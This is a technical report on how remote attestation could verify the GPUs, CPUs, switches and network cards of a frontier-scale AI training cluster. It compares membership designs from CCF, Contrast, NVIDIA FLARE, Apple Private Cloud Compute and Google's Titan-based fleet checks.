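# Attesting thousands of machines, switches and network cards as one trusted training cluster

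## What attestation proves and what a training cluster is made of

Remote attestation lets one computer check, over a network, that another is a genuine device from a known manufacturer and has loaded known software. The device records a hash of each piece of firmware and software as it starts, signs those hashes with a key held in its hardware, and sends them to a checking service. If the hashes match a list of expected values, the service reports that the device is acceptable. Another party can then act on that report, for instance by letting the device onto a network or giving it the key to an encrypted file.

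Companies train the largest AI models on clusters in which thousands of processors work on a single calculation. A frontier-scale run typically takes several months of continuous operation, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Anyone who can read the processors' memory can copy the model, and anyone who can tamper with the calculation can change what the model learns. Attesting the cluster means checking every device that could do either before it receives any keys, and keeping the result valid as machines fail and operators replace and update them. Manufacturers already sell many of the parts for this, but as of December 2026 no company appears to have published an account of a frontier-scale run that it attested from end to end.

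### One attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary for attestation. Its architecture is called RATS, for Remote ATtestation procedureS. The device being examined is the Attester, and it produces Evidence, a set of claims about its own state. A Verifier compares the evidence with Reference Values, the measurements it expects, which usually come from the manufacturer. It also relies on an Endorser, again usually the manufacturer, to vouch for the device's ability to measure itself and sign the result. The verifier then issues an Attestation Result to a Relying Party, which decides what the device may do. In a training cluster, the most important relying party is the key broker, the service that hands out decryption keys.

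NVIDIA's H100 GPU is a good worked example because outsiders have reconstructed its attestation procedure. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) did this by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source driver and intercepting the functions that fetch reports and certificates.

**Measured boot.** In the RATS architecture's generic example, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel before starting that. Each layer measures the next, and no layer may change its own measurement. Nothing measures the read-only code, so a verifier has to trust the manufacturer that it is sound, which is why it is called the root of trust. Measured boot only records what loaded, so the H100 adds secure boot, which refuses firmware without a valid signature. Its first security processor authenticates the firmware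 of the processor that manages the GPU, and on some boards a separate controller helps authenticate the security processor.

**The signing key.** During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on each GPU. At boot, the GPU combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key pair, the Attestation Key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. Altered firmware should therefore yield a different Attestation Key.

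**The certificate chain.** The verifier first collects five certificates, which lead from the attestation key through the device's identity, a provisioning authority and the GPU model up to NVIDIA's root. Three of them, including the root, come from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a forged set, so the verifier replaces the root it receives with its own copy. It checks each signature and asks NVIDIA's certificate-status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

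**The nonce and the evidence.** Next the verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number the GPU could not have predicted. The GPU returns a signed report that includes the nonce and 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions.

**Reference values.** The verifier uses those version numbers to download two signed files of expected measurements, one for the driver and one for the GPU's firmware. It compares them, record by record, with the report, and a single mismatch means failure. The download service also holds reference values for NVIDIA's network cards and switches, as the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* documents.

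An attestation result can be a simple pass or fail, but NVIDIA's contains the fields listed in its *GPU Claims*, including the nonce, the hardware model, a device identifier, the state of secure boot and debugging, and whether the reference files matched the versions on the GPU. A relying party can set its own policy based on these fields, such as refusing any GPU with debugging switched on.

**Key release.** NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this last step for Confidential Containers, open-source software that runs each workload in its own confidential virtual machine. An agent inside the virtual machine requests the model's decryption key from the key broker, then gathers evidence from the CPU and GPU and sends it to the broker, which forwards it to an attestation service. That service checks the evidence against policy and reference values,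 and may pass the GPU's part on to NVIDIA. If everything passes, the broker returns a token. The agent presents the token to request the key, which the broker delivers into protected memory. NVIDIA notes that the project's broker, Trustee, by default denies requests from clients that have not presented valid evidence.

Under the *KBS attestation protocol*, which Trustee uses, the virtual machine generates a public key, hashes it together with the broker's nonce, and includes the hash in the signed evidence. The broker can then encrypt the secret to this key, knowing that it belongs to the attested environment. An administrator who records the whole exchange on the network cannot decrypt the secret.

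All of this requires evidence from the CPU as well as the GPU, because the CPU sets up the GPU and feeds it data. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, the CPU signs a report of the virtual machine's boot measurements and the GPU supplies a separate report. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes clusters, treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in one report for the whole machine. Intel describes the same dependence in its attestation service. RATS calls such an assembly a composite device, in which one lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and passes it on. Birkholz and colleagues give the examples of a router with several slots and a group of routers that operators manage as one, and a training cluster fits the same description with far more parts.

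### How fresh the evidence is

A nonce stops an attacker from replaying last month's report, since last month's report contains the wrong number. What it dates is the signature, and the measurements under the signature may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues put this into two inequalities. Let *t*<sub>N</sub> be the time the verifier sends the nonce, *t*<sub>R</sub> the time it issues its result, *t*<sub>V</sub> the time the device recorded a measurement and *t*<sub>E</sub> the time it signed the evidence. The evidence is fresh if

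*t*<sub>R</sub> − *t*<sub>N</sub> < threshold,

but the measurement inside it is recent only if

(*t*<sub>R</sub> − *t*<sub>N</sub>) + (*t*<sub>E</sub> − *t*<sub>V</sub>) < threshold.

Suppose a server booted 30 days ago and answers a challenge in two seconds. The verifier learns that the signing key is live now and that certain software loaded at boot. It can calculate that the boot was 30 days ago only if it trusts the device to report its uptime correctly. The time between loading and attestation matters little for a bank login but a good deal for a training run, in which servers may go weeks without a reboot.

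There are two alternatives to nonces. A device can sign a timestamp, but this requires a trustworthy clock, and many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own. Alternatively, a central distributor can broadcast a changing number, called an epoch ID, which every device includes in its evidence until the next one arrives. Epoch IDs suit large fleets because the verifier does not have to store a separate nonce for each machine. However, they also allow a new attack, in which someone delays the broadcasts so that a verifier treats evidence from before a machine was compromised as current. Protecting the broadcasts against tampering, dropping and reordering does not prevent delays. With all of these methods, including nonces, a device's state can change immediately after it signs.

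### What a pass leaves open

A matching hash identifies the software but does not show that it is free of flaws. Gu and colleagues studied H100 GPUs running NVIDIA's own firmware in confidential mode and intercepted the commands that pass between the driver and the GPU's management processor. They decoded 1,588 command types and found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each command but leaves most of the surrounding bookkeeping data unencrypted in memory that the host controls. A hostile host can watch which calls are under way, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them by altering the queue pointers. A GPU with this weakness still passes attestation, because it is running exactly the firmware that NVIDIA published. Attestation likewise does not detect flaws in the training code.

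Passing attestation also doesn't guarantee how a machine behaves after boot. If an attacker exploits a bug in a running kernel and changes its memory, the boot-time hashes don't change. The hashes can also match on hardware that silently returns wrong arithmetic results.

The evidence also doesn't establish where a device is or who owns it. A manufacturer's certificate establishes only that the manufacturer made the device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, for which a check that admits every healthy laptop of the same brand would be useless. They suggest that an owner either list its devices' keys individually or run its own endorser for the machines on its premises. This problem is harder for tenants in a rented data centre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out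 that cloud customers must largely trust the provider's word that they get the same physical GPU each time, of the class they pay for, at the advertised site. It proposes a software workaround that needs no key from the manufacturer. A program times memory accesses across the chip to produce a stable fingerprint of the individual GPU, and adds network measurements that give a coarse location but are not precise enough to identify the building.

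Finally, valid reports from two devices don't prove that the devices are in the same machine. A CPU report from one server and a GPU report from another can each pass, and relay attacks exploit this. A separate claim has to describe how the devices are wired together. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional list of identifiers for the links between a switch chip and its GPUs, which a verifier could compare with what the GPUs report.

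### Why thousands of devices depend on each other

Few developers publish the layout of a large training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the one Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter model, and the methods of dividing the work are still in use. The weights alone take 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but each of Meta's GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta split the model in several ways at once.

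Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices into pieces. In the Llama 3 run, eight GPUs each held one piece and exchanged partial results within every layer. This exchange needs the fastest links available, so developers usually keep these groups inside one server. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth. Meta divided the layers among 16 groups, each of which passed its output to the next. One complete copy of the model therefore occupied 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, or 16 servers, and each GPU held roughly 3.2 billion parameters.

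Data parallelism then multiplies the copies. Meta ran 128 of them, which brings the total to 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs, and each copy processed different text. (For long inputs Meta added context parallelism, which divides the text itself among GPUs, and cut the number of copies to eight.) At the end of a step the 128 GPUs that hold the same slice of the model have 128 different gradients, the numbers that say how to adjust the weights. They combine them by an all-reduce:

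*G* = *g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g*<sub>128</sub>

Every worker receives the same total *G* and makes the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. Each worker's contribution is therefore included in the total that all the others apply.

Sharded training saves memory by dividing the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm maintains for each weight, among the workers instead of keeping 128 full copies. Each worker receives the summed gradient for its own shard, updates that shard, and sends the new weights to the others. Together, these two exchanges replace an all-reduce. Each worker therefore depends on its peers for the weights as well as the gradients.

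All of this happens in lockstep. A single GPU failure may force the whole job to restart, and one slow GPU can delay thousands of others. Because the machines depend on each other this way, a cluster operator must attest every one of them.

### An inventory for 16,384 GPUs

A run of Llama 3's size needs 2,048 eight-GPU servers. According to NVIDIA's guide to its DGX H100 server, each server contains two CPUs, eight GPUs, four NVSwitch chips that join the GPUs, eight single-port network cards for traffic between servers, two dual-port cards for storage and management, and a baseboard management controller, a small computer that can power the server on and off remotely. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 512 leaf, 512 spine and 256 core switches for a network joining 2,048 of the closely related H200 servers.

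| Device | Per server | In the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8 | 16,384 |
| NVSwitch chip | 4 | 8,192 |
| CPU | 2 | 4,096 |
| Network card, traffic between servers | 8 | 16,384 |
| Network card or DPU, storage and management | 2 | 4,096 |
| Baseboard management controller | 1 | 2,048 |
| InfiniBand switch, compute network | | 1,280 |
| **Total** | **25** | **52,480** |

So GPUs make up less than a third of the devices. According to NVIDIA's description of the board, each GPU connects to all four NVSwitch chips, so all the tensor-parallel traffic passes through them.

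The row for DPUs depends on the configuration. An early datasheet from NVIDIA (2022) listed two BlueField-3 DPUs per server, where the later guide lists ordinary dual-port cards. Using DPUs adds 4,096 small computers to the cluster, each with its own operating system to measure and its own management controller.

The total is a minimum. NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists 16 storage switches and 16 management switches for a block of 127 servers. Sixteen such blocks would add 512 switches, not counting any needed to connect the blocks. Each server also has ten solid-state drives. Meta's storage system for Llama 3 had 7,500 servers, more than three times the number of GPU servers in the run. Network designs also differ. Meta used Ethernet with one switch for every two GPU servers, or 1,024 switches at the bottom layer alone.

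Newer hardware uses fewer switch chips per GPU. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes GB200 racks in which 72 GPUs share 18 compute trays and 18 switch chips, and the trays use BlueField-3 DPUs. About 228 of these racks would hold 16,384 GPUs, with roughly 4,100 switch chips instead of 8,192. But each chip now connects 72 GPUs across a rack instead of eight in a box.

Some devices on the list do not have to pass attestation. If a confidential virtual machine encrypts and authenticates data before it reaches a network card or a disk, then the card, the switches beyond it and the storage servers handle only ciphertext, and the owner need not trust them to keep the data secret. However, NVIDIA warns that Confidential Containers leaves network traffic between applications outside its boundary, so applications must set up their own secure channels. GPUs and CPUs must always pass attestation because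 they compute on plaintext.

### Two threat models

How much of this an owner has to do depends on the adversary. The first case is an operator that checks its own fleet. It owns the machines, controls the building, and worries about an intruder who has altered firmware somewhere in the racks. Birkholz and colleagues call this network endpoint assessment. A device asks to join the network, and network equipment admits it only if its identity and software versions satisfy policy. The operator runs the verifier itself and can restrict admission to keys in its own inventory, which deals with the ownership problem. Encrypted memory is optional because the operator is allowed to read everything.

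A model owner who rents the cluster and does not trust the operator has a much harder problem, because the adversary now administers every host. Gu and colleagues list the attacks that the GPU's protections have to withstand. The operator can control the boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices, intercept traffic between CPU and GPU, and reflash GPUs, move them between virtual machines or pull them out. Every place where plaintext appears therefore needs a trusted execution environment. The verifier and the key broker also have to be outside the operator's control, since anyone who can edit the reference values or the policy can make a bad machine pass attestation.

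This stronger protection slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% on eight B200 GPUs, all of it from encrypting the traffic between them. They used a single server and did not measure traffic between servers, so the slowdown for 2,048 servers remains unknown.

It is also weak against physical attack by the operator, who has possession of the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, observes that manufacturers designed these environments to resist software attacks, and that newer ones have given up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. The survey gives this as the reason confidential cloud services are in effect joint products of a chipmaker and a cloud company. In practice the model owner distrusts the operator's administrators and software but still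 relies on the operator not to tamper with the hardware. A lab that trains in its own data centre but wants to guard against its own administrators is in much the same position.

Both kinds of owner want some mix of confidentiality and integrity. For a single trusted execution environment, Asad and Grunseid define confidentiality as encryption of memory under keys that the host never holds, and integrity as the hardware's detection of tampering with that memory. A whole run needs broader definitions. A run is confidential if only machines in its membership, the current list of those allowed to hold its keys, ever have the weights, optimizer state, gradients or training data in readable form. It has integrity if the final weights are the ones that the agreed code produces from the agreed data and settings alone. Neither property includes availability, and an operator can always switch the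 machines off. An operator checking its own fleet can use attestation to support both properties. The distrustful model owner cannot do without confidentiality. A developer who discovers tampering can go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work, but nobody can recall leaked weights.

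## Earlier distributed systems that admit only attested machines

A key broker can check one server and give it a key. A training cluster also needs a membership list, a rule for changing it, and a way to keep it correct when the machines that maintain it fail. Engineers have built these mechanisms for shared databases, web services, federated training and Apple's cloud AI service. These systems are either much smaller than a large training run or much more loosely connected, and they differ from one another most in who decides which machines belong.

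### A ledger that records its own members

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for a database that several organisations share but none fully controls, such as a ledger for a group of banks. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a service made of a few nodes, each running its code in an Intel SGX enclave, a trusted execution environment that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. One node, the primary, executes all writes and copies them to the others. A write becomes final when a majority of nodes hold both the write and a later signature over the whole ledger. A service with *n* nodes survives ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ crashes, so five nodes tolerate two.

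The membership list is part of the ledger. A new node generates an identity key inside its enclave and asks the primary to let it join. The service checks the node's evidence and looks up its code measurement in a ledger table of permitted versions. If both pass, the service lists the node as pending, and the organisations that govern the service vote on whether to make it trusted. All trusted nodes share two secrets, the private key that identifies the service to users and the ledger secret that encrypts confidential entries. A node can receive these secrets only after its evidence has passed.

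Members add a permitted code version in the same way, by voting on a proposal that is recorded in the ledger for auditors. The default rules require a strict majority of members, but the rules are a program that members can replace. Howard and colleagues give the example of rules that let a member who also operates the machines add or remove nodes alone.

A node that crashes cannot resume from its own disk, because the disk belongs to the untrusted host, which could supply an old copy of the ledger. The node has to join again as a new node with a new identity key.

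Removing a node takes two transactions. The first marks the node as retiring, and once it is final the node no longer counts towards a majority. The primary then writes a second transaction marking the node as retired, and the operator can switch the machine off once that transaction is final. The extra step ensures that any node that might later become primary has a record of the removal.

If a majority of nodes fail at once, the ledger can't accept any more writes, including votes. Members then have to restart the service from a surviving copy of the ledger, which is encrypted. To allow this, CCF splits the key that protects the ledger secret into shares, up to one per member. Any *k* shares can rebuild the key, and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. Members send their shares to the recovering service, which reassembles the key inside an enclave. The restarted service has a new identity,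 so users can tell that it was recovered and that the most recent entries may be missing.

Howard and colleagues measured a five-node service in Microsoft's cloud, using a small application that stores and retrieves 20-character messages. It handled 64,800 writes or 881,000 reads a second. Without SGX, the same application handled 118,000 writes or 1.24 million reads a second, so the enclaves reduced write speed by about 45% and read speed by about 29%. A JavaScript version inside the enclaves handled 15,700 writes a second. Extra nodes increase read capacity but not write capacity, because any node can answer a read but only the primary can write.

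They also tested replacing a failed node in a system with three nodes and three voting members. When they killed the primary, writes stopped until the other two nodes had elected a new one, but reads continued. A fourth node then joined as pending, two members voted for it, and a single transaction made it trusted and marked the dead node as retiring. Users kept writing during this process, and the ledger grew by more than 10,000 entries between the fourth node's arrival and its admission.

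This design relies heavily on attestation because CCF's method of keeping copies identical can handle nodes that crash but not nodes that send false messages. Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols can handle both, but they typically need two-thirds of the nodes to follow the protocol. Howard and colleagues consider that condition unrealistic in a cloud, where the parties don't each run their own node. They assume instead that an enclave behaves correctly once it has passed attestation, although they acknowledge that researchers have broken SGX's protections several times.

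### One coordinator for a whole deployment

Edgeless Systems, a German confidential-computing company, built the MarbleRun framework for services made from SGX enclaves, and later Contrast for workloads on Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across many machines. In both, the owner writes a manifest that lists the permitted workloads and their reference values, and a single program, the Coordinator, admits only workloads that match it.

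Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* explains that the Coordinator runs in a confidential container inside the cluster. The owner's command-line tool first attests the Coordinator and then gives it the manifest. No workload can start until this has happened, according to Edgeless Systems' *set manifest*. Each workload runs in its own confidential virtual machine and sends its evidence to the Coordinator, which compares it with the manifest and issues a certificate. Edgeless Systems' *Certificate authority* describes how two workloads exchange certificates when they connect, so neither has to examine the other's evidence. An outsider can check the deployment by attesting only the Coordinator and reading the manifest.

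In a cluster of 2,048 servers, the model owner would therefore make one check and the Coordinator would make 2,048. This arrangement also suits an owner who distrusts the operator, because although the Coordinator runs on the operator's machines, the operator's administrators cannot read its memory or change its rules without detection.

The evidence must cover more than the virtual machine's boot image, because a hostile host could start a genuine virtual machine and load the wrong container into it. Contrast therefore gives each workload a policy listing the container images, environment variables, storage mounts and calls from the host that it may accept. As Edgeless Systems explains, the hypervisor must supply a hash of this policy when it starts the virtual machine, and the CPU includes the hash in its signed report. Software inside the virtual machine checks the policy it receives against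 that hash and stops if they don't match.

Without the rule about calls from the host, *EnclaveX* points out, a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. *EnclaveX* has its own coordinator that releases keys to an application only after measuring it, so access to the surrounding virtual machine is not enough to obtain them. *EnclaveX* also registers an identifier for each virtual machine to guarantee that only one instance of it is running. The published test of *EnclaveX* used one server with one GPU.

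By default, Contrast runs only one copy of the Coordinator, and if that copy restarts, it loses the secret from which it derives its signing key. It then refuses all requests from workloads until someone with the matching recovery key supplies the secret again. Edgeless Systems recommends at least three copies, so that a restarted one can attest to a running copy and get the secret from it. During an outage, new workloads cannot join, but those that already have certificates can presumably keep communicating with each other.

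The Coordinator stores every past manifest in Kubernetes under the manifest's hash and signs a pointer to the latest one, so that it can find its manifest after a restart. If an administrator edits a stored manifest, it no longer matches its hash. But the signature alone can't show whether someone has restored an older manifest by putting back its signed pointer. CCF avoids this kind of rollback by making crashed nodes rejoin from scratch.

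### Participants that check each other

In federated learning, each organisation trains a shared model on its own records and sends only model updates to a server, which combines them. The organisations may not trust one another, so NVIDIA's federated learning software, FLARE, lets each one decide which participants to accept.

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing* describes how each participant collects evidence about its hardware, GPU driver and other components, and has it validated and signed. The participant presents the resulting token to the others, who compare its claims with their own security policies. A component called CCManager generates the local token, then collects and checks everyone else's. If another participant's token fails, a site may decline to take part in the job and exchange no models, according to NVIDIA.

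FLARE has separate modules for evidence from AMD and Intel confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA GPUs and Azure's confidential containers. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes the complete design for protecting a model's owner, but the current implementation supports only AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs on an organisation's own premises. Intel and cloud versions are still to come.

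Google's Private AI Compute also uses mutual attestation within a single company's service. It processes users' AI requests on several machines at once, and those machines attest to each other before they set up encrypted connections.

The cost of mutual attestation rises quickly with the number of machines. Kocaoğullar, Petri and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Whisper*, count the checks when every node must verify every other. Each of *n* nodes checks *n* − 1 others, which gives

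*n*(*n* − 1) = *n*² − *n*.

If every member must check every other, ten organisations need 90 checks, and a cluster of 2,048 servers would need 4,192,256. Replacing one server would add 4,094 more, because the new server and each of the 2,047 others must check each other.

The proposed alternative lets machines rely on each other's checks. If A has attested B, and B has evidence that C passed attestation, A accepts C without checking it. At best, this takes about 2*n* checks for *n* nodes, or 4,096 for a cluster of 2,048. Nodes spread the results by gossip, regularly exchanging them with a few other nodes. In a simulated network of 200 nodes, each round took 0.158 seconds and sent about 21.5 kibibytes. The method also works between machines that have no attestation protocol in common, if a third machine supports both of their protocols.

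The saving depends on B reporting honestly about C. Kocaoğullar and colleagues add an extension to limit the damage from an attacker who has broken a node's hardware protection, but their basic argument relies on attested nodes being truthful, as CCF does. They designed the protocol for networks such as self-driving cars, where nodes come and go and no central party can manage them. They criticise earlier group attestation schemes, including those that collect results up a tree, for assuming that one trusted party deploys the network. That criticism has little force for a training cluster, which normally does have such a party.

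### Apple's public list of permitted software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's own device determines which machines are acceptable. Apple publishes the software image of every production release and enters it in an append-only log, according to its announcement (quoted in Willison, 2024). A device sends data only to nodes that can attest to running software in the log. Apple can still change the software, but devices won't accept nodes that run a secret version.

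Before that, each node has to obtain a certificate from Apple. Apple describes the process in an attachment to Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), a restricted-use audit report. An automated toolkit collects each node's measurements and compares them with the approved values in the log, and other checks confirm that the node arrived unchanged from the factory. The process requires a quorum of several people, and a node must pass all five checks before an offline certificate authority signs its certificate. One signing session may cover thousands of nodes. The auditors found the controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026, though they did not examine the physical security that outside companies provide at some sites.

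Larger requests can run on several nodes together, and the phone can't easily inspect all of them, so the nodes need a way to admit each other. Apple's security guide has a topic called Transitive Trust. According to its summary, in a copy of the contents list that ConductAtlas captured, nodes validate other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device. The reasoning is the same as in *Careful Whisper*, where a device trusts the first node and relies on it to check the next.

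A public log shows which software runs but not whether it does what its documentation says. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note that Apple releases only part of the source code and that outsiders cannot rebuild the published binaries from it. They tested the live service by altering the tokens that devices use to prove they may access it. When they overwrote a token's signature with zeros, the node still accepted the token. Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature, but they concluded that it does not seem to be active. This flaw concerns the admission of users, not machines, and an attacker would still need another valid token. Still, the flaw is a good reason to attest a machine's settings along with its code.

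In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two protections it added because it did not build these machines or run the buildings. The first is an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, which helps to solve the ownership problem that manufacturers' certificates leave open. The second is a requirement that software attestation rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. A signing key stolen from one vendor should not be enough to pass off a false machine. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

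### Removing a member

All four systems can keep a bad machine out more easily than they can undo its admission. In CCF, members can vote to remove a node, but the node has already held the ledger secret and the service's private key. Removing it doesn't stop anyone who extracted those keys from decrypting the ledger, so the service also has to generate new keys and share them only with the remaining nodes. CCF supports this, but the new keys protect only later entries.

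The table of permitted code versions has a similar limit. CCF reads it when a node tries to join, so removing a flawed version would block new nodes that run it but would not evict existing ones. The operator would have to replace those one by one.

The owner of a Contrast deployment can expel a workload by setting a new manifest that omits it, which makes the workload fail its next check. But a thousand identical workers may share one manifest entry, so deleting the entry would shut out all of them. Excluding one suspect machine requires a rule that identifies its hardware. Contrast also derives a secret for each workload from the Coordinator's seed and a fixed name, for uses such as disk encryption. Edgeless Systems states that this secret stays the same across manifest updates as long as the name does. A restarted workload can therefore read its old files, but an expelled workload that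 kept the secret could read them too.

Expulsion is simplest in FLARE, where the other sites can refuse to work with a participant. In PCC, devices ignore any node whose software is missing from the log. The log is append-only, so Apple can't withdraw a flawed release by deleting its entry and needs another mechanism, such as an expiry date or a list of revoked versions. PCC also limits what a compromised node can collect. Dittmar and colleagues explain that the service picks nodes at random and hides users' network addresses, which makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised machine.

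### Which designs suit thousands of synchronised workers

| | CCF | Contrast | FLARE | Apple PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides admission | Existing nodes check evidence; members vote | Coordinator, following the owner's manifest | Each participant, by its own policy | Apple certifies nodes; each user's device checks their software |
| If the decider fails | A minority of nodes can fail; after that, *k* members must supply key shares | No new admissions until a peer or key holder restores the Coordinator | Other participants still decide for themselves | No new certificates, but devices can still check existing nodes |
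| How a member leaves | Vote and two ledger transactions, then new keys | New manifest that excludes it | Others refuse to work with it | Devices reject software missing from the log |
| Number of machines | 5 in the speed test, 3 in the replacement test | Not stated | Not stated | Thousands in one certificate session |

Apple's number is not comparable with the others because its nodes mostly handle separate requests, and a device that finds one node unacceptable can use another. Workers in a training run proceed in lockstep, so they must all use the same membership list and switch to a new one at the same moment. If half of them still list a server that the other half have removed, the all-reduce stalls or includes a contribution it should have left out.

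FLARE's rule suits small groups for this reason as well as for its overhead. If a hospital withdraws from a federated job, the others can train without it, but a synchronous run stops entirely if one server refuses to work with another. Separate policies are also of little use if all the machines serve one model owner. Mutual refusal might still make sense between a few large clusters with different owners, each managing its own machines.

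CCF is the only one of the four with a built-in way to change the whole list in a single transaction. But its consensus method would be a poor choice for the training servers, because with 2,048 voting nodes, every write would have to reach 1,025 of them before it became final. It would be better to run a separate CCF service of perhaps five nodes, which keeps the membership list and treats the training servers as clients. Each version of the list would have a number, and workers would derive their session keys from a secret issued for that version. A server that missed an update, or that the owner had removed, could not decrypt the current traffic.

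Recording the list, with one entry for each of the 52,480 devices in a Llama-sized cluster, would take less than a second at the 64,800 writes a second that Howard and colleagues measured. Their test didn't include verifying certificates and measurements, which would probably take most of the time.

The voting rules would have to change, however, because members cannot vote on every failed server during a run that lasts months, especially when thousands of GPUs are idle until a spare joins. CCF's programmable rules could let the operator replace machines without a vote but require the members' votes for any new software version. The operator could then admit only machines that run approved software. It could still admit a genuine server in a place where someone can tamper with it, so the owner would also want an inventory like Apple's hardware ledger.

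Contrast's Coordinator scales more directly, since its work grows in proportion to the number of machines and its certificates mean that workers don't have to check each other. But a Coordinator outage is a bigger problem for a synchronous training run than for a web service, which can run for hours without admitting new machines. The training run can continue only until a server fails, and then all the other servers have to wait for the Coordinator as well as for the replacement. Running three copies of the Coordinator makes this much less likely. The certificates also show only that a workload passed attestation when it started, so the run needs some other way to tell workers that a peer is no longer a member.

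Apple's software log and hardware ledger would carry over with few changes, because neither depends on how the machines divide their work, but PCC's promise to keep nothing would not. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security review, observes that the promise to use personal data only for the user's request may hold if PCC only runs models, but cannot hold in general. The purpose of a training run is to retain what it learns from its data, and it saves checkpoints that later machines must be able to decrypt. Whoever controls admission to the run therefore controls access to the model, including any version saved before a new machine joined. This makes the coordinator the most valuable target in the cluster, and a model owner who fears physical tampering by the operator would do better to keep the coordinator in a different building.

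## How large cloud operators check their own server fleets

Google, Microsoft and Amazon check their cloud servers before giving them customers' work. They designed the checks to protect against intruders, tampered hardware and rogue employees, more than to let customers verify the operator. In each design, a security chip starts before the main processor, and the server can later use a secret only if it has booted approved software. A company that rents the servers to train a model benefits from these checks, but it mostly has to take the operator's word for the results.

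### Google's sealed credentials

Google designed its first Titan security chip in 2014. According to *Titan hardware chip*, Google installs the chips in servers, network equipment and other data-centre devices, where a chip may protect a CPU, a baseboard management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. Titan sits between that processor and the flash memory that holds its boot firmware. When the power comes on, Titan keeps the processor in reset while it tests its own memory and verifies its own firmware. It then checks the signature on the processor's firmware and lets the processor start only if the signature is valid.

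Google registers the chips at the factory. In a secure room with no people inside, each chip generates a secret and burns it into its own fuses. A provisioning device signs a record containing the chip's public key, and the record goes into a Google database. When a server later joins the production network, Google can look up its chip's key there. A match shows that the device is genuine and that Google expects to have it.

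After boot, Titan mainly protects the machine's credential, a private key with a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines in the production fleet check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic. Google seals the credential, encrypting it so that Titan will decrypt it only on a machine that has booted particular software. According to Google, the update management system first sends the credential service the versions a machine should run. The credential service then gets an encryption key bound to those versions from Titan, checks that the key has the right conditions attached, and issues a credential encrypted under it. The machine stores the encrypted credential on disk, and at each boot Titan decrypts it only if the measurements match.

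Google calls this implicit attestation. If a machine can use its credential, it must have booted the approved software, so its peers don't need to ask for evidence. The method also makes it easy to force out old software. If a kernel version has a flaw, Google releases a patched version, issues new credentials that only the patched version can open, and revokes the old ones. These steps affect machines already in the fleet, unlike CCF's table of permitted versions.

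Titan's own firmware could also have a flaw, so the hardware derives a separate key for each firmware version. Firmware version *X* can obtain the key for version *v* only if

*v* ≤ *X*.

After a serious flaw, Google seals new credentials under a higher version's key, which the flawed firmware cannot derive.

### The check before a job starts

Many newer servers have several roots of trust. One might measure what booted on the main CPU, and another what booted on a network card with its own processor. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains how the company checks them together. For each machine, Google's control plane writes and signs a policy that lists every root of trust, along with its unique hardware identity, firmware version, expected measurements and position in the machine. The policy changes when a repair replaces a part.

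Before assigning work, the job scheduler fetches the policy, sends nonces to the roots of trust and checks their signed replies against the policy. The baseboard management controller passes the messages along but can't forge replies because it doesn't have the signing keys. If the replies all match, the machine receives short-lived credentials for the job. Google requires these credentials for any meaningful use of a networked service.

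Google designed this check to keep working when other services fail. Each policy is stored on the machine it describes, and each verifier's operating system includes the keys for checking policies. Google sends out the list of revoked policies in advance, so the scheduler doesn't have to query a central database. A central outage doesn't stop new admissions, whereas it would with Contrast. But a scheduler with an old revocation list could accept a policy that Google has revoked.

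A machine that fails attestation gets no customer jobs. The repair system tries to reinstall its software automatically, and the machine has to pass before it can work again. Google says most failures come from bugs in software releases, although some may be malicious. If failures rise during a release, the system halts the release and alerts engineers. A training cluster would need the same safeguard, since one faulty update could disqualify thousands of its servers at once.

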